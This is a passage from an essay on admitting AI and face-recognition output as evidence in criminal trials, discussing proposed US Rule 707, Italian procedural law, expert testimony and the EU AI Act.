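Quattrocolo's premise would be stronger if it required an effective means of testing the result, which might be the source code, a working copy of the program or both. For a face recognition model trained on data, tests on similar photographs may be the best evidence available. The defendant would then know roughly how often the program is wrong, but might still be unable to find out whether it made a mistake in his case.

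### Proposed Rule 707

American rule-makers have been considering whether test results can replace an explanation. Under Rule 702, an expert who relies on software has to show that her methods are reliable. The rule does not clearly apply if a party offers the output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a face recognition result presented by someone who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards of Rule 702 to such evidence.

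The committee voted 8-1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and the public could comment until February 2026. The Department of Justice, which voted against, thought Rule 702 already covered the problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Other critics feared that the cost of experts would favour the richer side. Quattrocolo has a similar concern about equality of arms, but here it is an objection to a rule meant to make evidence more reliable.

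In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and to require reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under a draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have access to it and whether the output is reproducible.

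The note also says that a court should usually find that the reliability of a system nobody can explain has not been proved. But a party could overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and establish a low error rate, for instance through validation studies. Quattrocolo's 2019 account leaves no room for this exception, because she thinks a result that nobody can explain cannot be justified. The committee's approach would let courts use a well-tested face recognition system, but it would do less for a defendant who says the system was wrong in his case. The committee acknowledges that he cannot cross-examine the system.

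Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee held back the revised draft in May 2026 for further study, and no version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

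Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes another solution in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI systems. A police officer could then no longer simply testify that ChatGPT had named the defendant as the culprit. Courts could still admit some AI statements, using the existing hearsay framework to decide which ones.

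## What judges and experts can do with evidence they cannot check themselves

In February 2026 Italy's Court of Cassation, its highest court for criminal appeals, declared an appeal inadmissible partly because the judgments it cited did not contain the principles the lawyer attributed to them. The judges suspected a generative AI program had supplied the references, and ordered the appellant to pay 3,000 euros. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, reproduces the passage in which they go through the citations one by one. Judges can check citations themselves because reading case law is part of their job, but they have no comparable way to check a face match or the decoded contents of a phone on their own.

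A judge who cannot check algorithmic evidence herself depends on the parties to expose its flaws. If the defence cannot test the program, which is the imbalance Quattrocolo describes, its lawyer can say only that the result might be wrong, as any evidence might be. The prosecution, meanwhile, can offer a name or a precise figure. Even a careful and impartial judge then has no particular reason to question the output, so an unreliable result can become part of the judgment without anyone having defended it.

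Much depends on who has to prove that a program worked correctly. In June 2026 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, annulled a public competition for an IT manager post. Galgani explains that the candidates had taken their written tests on an outside company's platform, and that the administration could produce neither the source code nor the system logs to prove that the tests were correct and unaltered. The burden of proof was on the administration, so the candidate who complained did not have to find the fault. A defendant seems to deserve at least as much protection, since the prosecution has to prove guilt. But a criminal court weighs a program's match together with the other evidence, and may never ask for separate proof that the program worked.

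### Legal proof by habit

In 2022 Quattrocolo warned that a misplaced belief in the machine's infallibility could bring back legal proof, the system in which the law fixes the weight of evidence in advance. If judges accepted every match as conclusive, the effect would be much the same even without a statute, because their own doubts would no longer count.

Quattrocolo leaves the weight of a match open because no general rule can fix it. The value of testimony depends on many things about the witness, the value of digital evidence depends on the technical features of the software, and these factors combine differently from case to case.

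Galgani cites research showing that people often rely too heavily on algorithmic suggestions, and she sees no reason to think that judges would do much better. The same research found that people also distrust such suggestions without good cause. This distrust can harm defendants too, for example if a judge dismisses a phone record that places the accused across the city from the crime.

One possible safeguard is a rule of corroboration. Ubertis (2024), in *Perizia, prova scientifica e intelligenza artificiale nel processo penale*, quotes Mitja Gialuz's view that an AI output is a mere clue, which other evidence must always support. Gialuz bases this on EU data protection rules about automated decisions. Strictly speaking, this rule too fixes the weight of evidence in advance, though in the defendant's favour, and Italian law already has a similar rule for the statements of accomplices. Corroboration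 would prevent a conviction based only on a program's match, but it would offer little protection if the supporting evidence came from a witness who had already heard whom the program picked.

Ubertis, who also writes on Italian criminal procedure, insists that a judge must be free to refuse a predictive program's answer, but he does not rule out making her give fuller reasons when she refuses. That seems a mistake, because if disagreeing with the program takes three more pages than agreeing with it, a judge with a full list of cases has an incentive to agree. Quattrocolo is worried about judges making a habit of this.

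### Article 189 and the face match

Quattrocolo reads Article 189 as requiring the judge to ask what a new digital tool can actually demonstrate, after hearing both sides and before admitting or weighing the evidence. For testimony, documents and the other regulated kinds of evidence, the legislature decided what each can prove when it wrote the code. Nobody has done this for a new digital tool, so the judge has to do it herself. The article allows her to admit unregulated evidence if it is suited to establishing the facts and does not interfere with anyone's moral freedom.

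Her test case is whether face recognition identifies a person or only finds similarities between two images. The AI Justice Atlas' *Italy* (2026) describes SARI, the Italian police system, in enough detail to answer this for that system. The program locates the face in the picture, adjusts the image to bring out its main features and converts the face into a series of numbers. It compares these with the faces in the database and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. A trained operator then decides whether a proposed match is right.

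SARI's results show only which of the faces it searched scored as most similar to the face in the picture. The operator identifies the defendant. A prosecutor could fairly use the list to explain why the police began to investigate him. To prove that he is the man in the picture, the prosecutor would need the operator's evidence or some other identification. The defence could then ask the operator whether she compared the original photograph or the adjusted one, whether she had already seen the scores, and how many other candidates she rejected and why.

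Italian law has names for these two uses. A "means of searching for evidence", such as a wiretap, helps investigators find evidence, while a "means of proof", such as testimony, puts it before the judge. Quattrocolo describes face recognition as a means of searching for evidence and puts a question mark after "means of proof". The question mark is justified, going by the Atlas's account of SARI.

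Ubertis would apply Article 190, the ordinary rule on admission, to new scientific evidence instead of Article 189. The code already regulates expert reports, documents and the recognition of voices, and an expert report does not become an unregulated kind of evidence because its science is unusual. He also fears that using Article 189 could compromise the judge's impartiality. In the American system that inspired this use of the article, a judge screens the evidence and a jury decides the case. An Italian judge who declares at the outset that a program is reliable may also have to decide on guilt, after already taking a position on part of that question.

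At the admission stage, Ubertis would ask only whether a tool can produce a result that people can rationally check and justify. He would assess how convincing the result is only at the verdict.

The two routes probably have the same outcome for a completely opaque program, because a result that nobody can check fails both tests. Ubertis writes that it would be senseless to admit evidence if the judge could give no reasonable criteria for evaluating it. The choice matters more for a tool that has been tested a few times and has a disputed error rate. Quattrocolo's judge would first have to be satisfied that the tool can show what the prosecutor says it shows. Ubertis would not make the party that offers evidence prove its relevance, so the tool would be admitted more easily. Quattrocolo's route protects a defendant better against the prosecution's software, but it could also obstruct a defendant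 who wants to rely on data from his own smartwatch.

### Court experts and party experts

In Italian criminal trials, the judge appoints an expert (*perito*) when a case calls for technical, scientific or artistic skill. Each party can also appoint a consultant, even if the judge has not appointed an expert. Lawyers question all of them under the rules for witnesses, as far as those rules apply.

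Ubertis concludes that the court's expert (*perito*) is not a neutral authority who ranks above the parties' consultants. He cites a 1999 Constitutional Court ruling that judges may rely on a party's consultant, without appointing a *perito*, if the consultant's conclusions are well founded, complete and convincing. A defence consultant who finds a fault in the police software can therefore persuade the judge even if the court's expert missed it.

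Consultants can also take part while experts are collecting and processing the evidence. When the evidence involves software, this may be more useful than a good cross-examination. A consultant who is present when the laboratory copies a phone can note the version of the tool, the settings and any error messages, details that may be impossible to recover a year later.

Ubertis says that even a judge who knows how to program must appoint an expert, because the parties cannot cross-examine the judge. She needs what he calls, borrowing from the scholar Oreste Dominioni, a "culture of criteria", which means knowing how to ask whether a method is valid and whether the expert applied it properly. The Court of Cassation has added the expert's competence and independence to the *Daubert* criteria. Independence is particularly difficult to ensure with commercial software, since the people who know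 a program best often work for the company that sells it.

### When the expert cannot see inside either

Ubertis accepts that nobody can at present determine the internal state of some AI systems at a given moment, especially neural networks, and that complete control over how they run is therefore impossible. In place of complete control he proposes "meaningful human control", a phrase from United Nations debates on autonomous weapons. A court could use an AI result on five conditions:

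- The makers have published how the system works, and other scientists have reviewed it.
- The court knows the system's potential error rate.
- Someone has explained the formula well enough for the judge, the parties and their lawyers to understand the rule behind it.
- The parties can contest which data went in, how the makers grouped them and what correlations the system drew.
- The judge justifies accepting the result in the light of everything that emerged at trial.

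Experts would check the first three conditions, meet the fourth through their debate and give the judge what she needs for the fifth. Ubertis would let investigators use a system that fails these conditions to look for leads, but he would not let a court use the result at trial.

Experts could measure a face recognition model's error rate, and they might obtain a description of its training data. The third condition is harder to meet. Ubertis, writing with predictive programs in mind, speaks of translating the formula into the "legal rule" underneath it, but a face recognition model applies no legal rule, and nobody may be able to state the rule it does apply. If the condition requires an explanation of the particular match, it excludes the model. Quattrocolo takes a position close to this in a 2019 article that Ubertis cites with approval, where she treats opacity as a bar to using evidence.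 If a general account of how such models work is enough, the court can admit the model's output, but the defendant still won't learn why the model matched him to the image.

Ubertis also suggests having the experts run several AI systems on the same question. If the systems agree, the court can trust the answer more, and if they disagree, it might use none of them. Other Italian scholars he cites add that the systems should be made by different companies, as with backup systems in aircraft.

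How much agreement is worth depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two programs wrongly matches different people once in 100,000 comparisons. If their errors were unrelated, both would make the same false match only once in ten billion. But an innocent man who closely resembles the robber may well fool both of them. If the second program repeats half of the first one's false matches, the rate at which both are wrong is:

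1/100,000 × 1/2 = 1/200,000

In that case, the second program has only halved the number of false matches. Disagreement between the two programs may be more useful in practice, because it gives the defence a specific reason for doubt without anyone having to examine the inner workings of either one.

Lasagni, another author Ubertis discusses, doubts that people review automated decisions well enough for their review to be an effective remedy. Ubertis replies that Lasagni imagines the judge working alone, without the parties and their experts. This is a good reply when there is a fault an expert could find, such as an altered image or a wrong setting. But when the model is opaque to everyone, adding experts will not explain how it produced a match. They can only measure its error rate and admit what they don't know, and the judge should then give the match less weight.

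### Asking for the right tools

Quattrocolo's longer-term remedy is for lawyers and computer scientists to collaborate again, starting before a tool is built. Developers of older, rule-based legal software had to work closely with lawyers, but systems that work from past cases have largely replaced that software. Courts now struggle to adapt to products designed without legal knowledge. She wants lawyers to specify first what justice needs, and computer scientists then to build it to the highest standards of their field. A shared vocabulary, which the university courses already starting in 2022 were meant to create, would make this possible.

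For face recognition, lawyers might ask for a program that keeps the records needed to reconstruct a search and never displays the word "identified" beside a similarity score. These features are easy to add if someone requests them at the start. This remedy won't work for every device, though, because nobody will consult a criminal lawyer when designing a household product such as a refrigerator.

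According to the AI Justice Atlas, Italy also had no compulsory AI training for people who work in criminal justice as of June 2026, although a ministerial observatory had agreed to promote joint courses for judges and lawyers. Galgani points out that a draft government decree set out ambitious plans for AI training but provided no new money.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Its high-risk class includes systems for evaluating the reliability of evidence during the investigation or prosecution of crimes, remote biometric identification, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. The Act sets requirements for these systems on risk assessment, the quality of training data, accuracy and human oversight. It also mentions the problem Quattrocolo raises, the "difficulty in challenging their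 results in court".

The heading on evidence covers only programs that assess whether a statement or document is reliable. A program does not fall under it merely because its output later becomes evidence. The refrigerator in Quattrocolo's murder case would not fall under any of the three headings.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, courts will hear evidence from systems whose makers do not have to meet these requirements.

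Even full compliance with the AI Act would not settle whether a court should admit an AI system's output. According to Galgani, Quattrocolo's January 2025 article, *Intelligenza artificiale e processo penale: le novità dell'AI Act*, criticises the Act for addressing mainly the market instead of the institutions responsible for fundamental guarantees. Galgani also quotes a related point from Gibelli's *AI Act e procedimento penale italiano* (2026), that the Act brings a logic of technical standardisation into criminal proceedings by treating AI essentially as a product.

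A manufacturer can show that its program meets the standards before selling it. The trial court has to decide whether the program was right about one blurred picture, and whether the defence had a fair chance to dispute the result. The conformity paperwork may help, since it gives a defence expert something to examine. But a judge who took a certificate of conformity as proof that the match was correct would be reviving legal proof in another form, by treating the regulator, rather than the machine, as infallible.

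It is also unclear whether a breach of the Act would keep evidence out. Italian lawyers have long disagreed about the reach of Article 191 of the code, which makes evidence acquired in breach of a legal prohibition unusable. Galgani wants the law to state expressly that courts may not use results obtained through a disproportionate intrusion on fundamental rights.

### What Law 132 reserves to the judge

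Under Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, only the judge may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and how to rule. This supports the free evaluation of evidence, but it concerns judges' own use of AI. It doesn't regulate when a prosecutor may offer a program's output as proof or what the defence may inspect, so the argument over Articles 189 and 190 continues.

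Lawyers disagree about what Article 15 forbids. Gianluca Grasso, a judge at the Court of Cassation whom the AI Justice Atlas quotes, reads it as a ban on using AI to assess evidence. Galgani thinks a judge may take help from AI as long as she remains responsible for the decision. The history of the text favours Galgani, because the original bill allowed AI "exclusively" for organisational work and legal research, and parliament dropped that wording. Neither reading prevents a judge from deferring to the program, because even if she follows it every time, she has still formally made each decision herself.

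Quattrocolo returned to the law in a February 2026 article, which Galgani cites on three points. The first is that AI may change how people in the justice system reason, whatever task they give it. The second is that letting the justice ministry and two government agencies select and monitor the tools judges use raises concerns about the balance between institutions. The third is that parliament's brief instructions left the government wide discretion over the decrees that were to regulate the use of AI by the police and in preliminary investigations.

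The government has used that discretion for face recognition. Its June 2026 draft added an Article 359-ter to the code, under which a prosecutor would normally need a judge's authorisation to search for someone with live cameras. Courts could not use results obtained outside the permitted cases. The draft also required officers to document their review of any AI output, so that others could later reconstruct how the officers reached a decision. The government approved the decree with some changes on 4 August, as reported in Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists safeguards including checks by both prosecutor and judge, a ban on permanent biometric archives and the deletion of images after seven days.

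Galgani thought the draft could give the defence real help with live systems, because ministers would have to set minimum standards of accuracy and specify what technical information must accompany a request for authorisation. She found it less reassuring on searches of recorded footage, where it required much less disclosure, even for a robbery filmed by a shop camera.

The seven-day limit protects the privacy of everyone else who walked past the camera, but it may hurt the defendant. The draft required the police to keep unalterable logs of each search for five years. If nobody copies the images into the case file before the system deletes them, an expert appointed months later could learn from the log that a search took place but could not repeat it.
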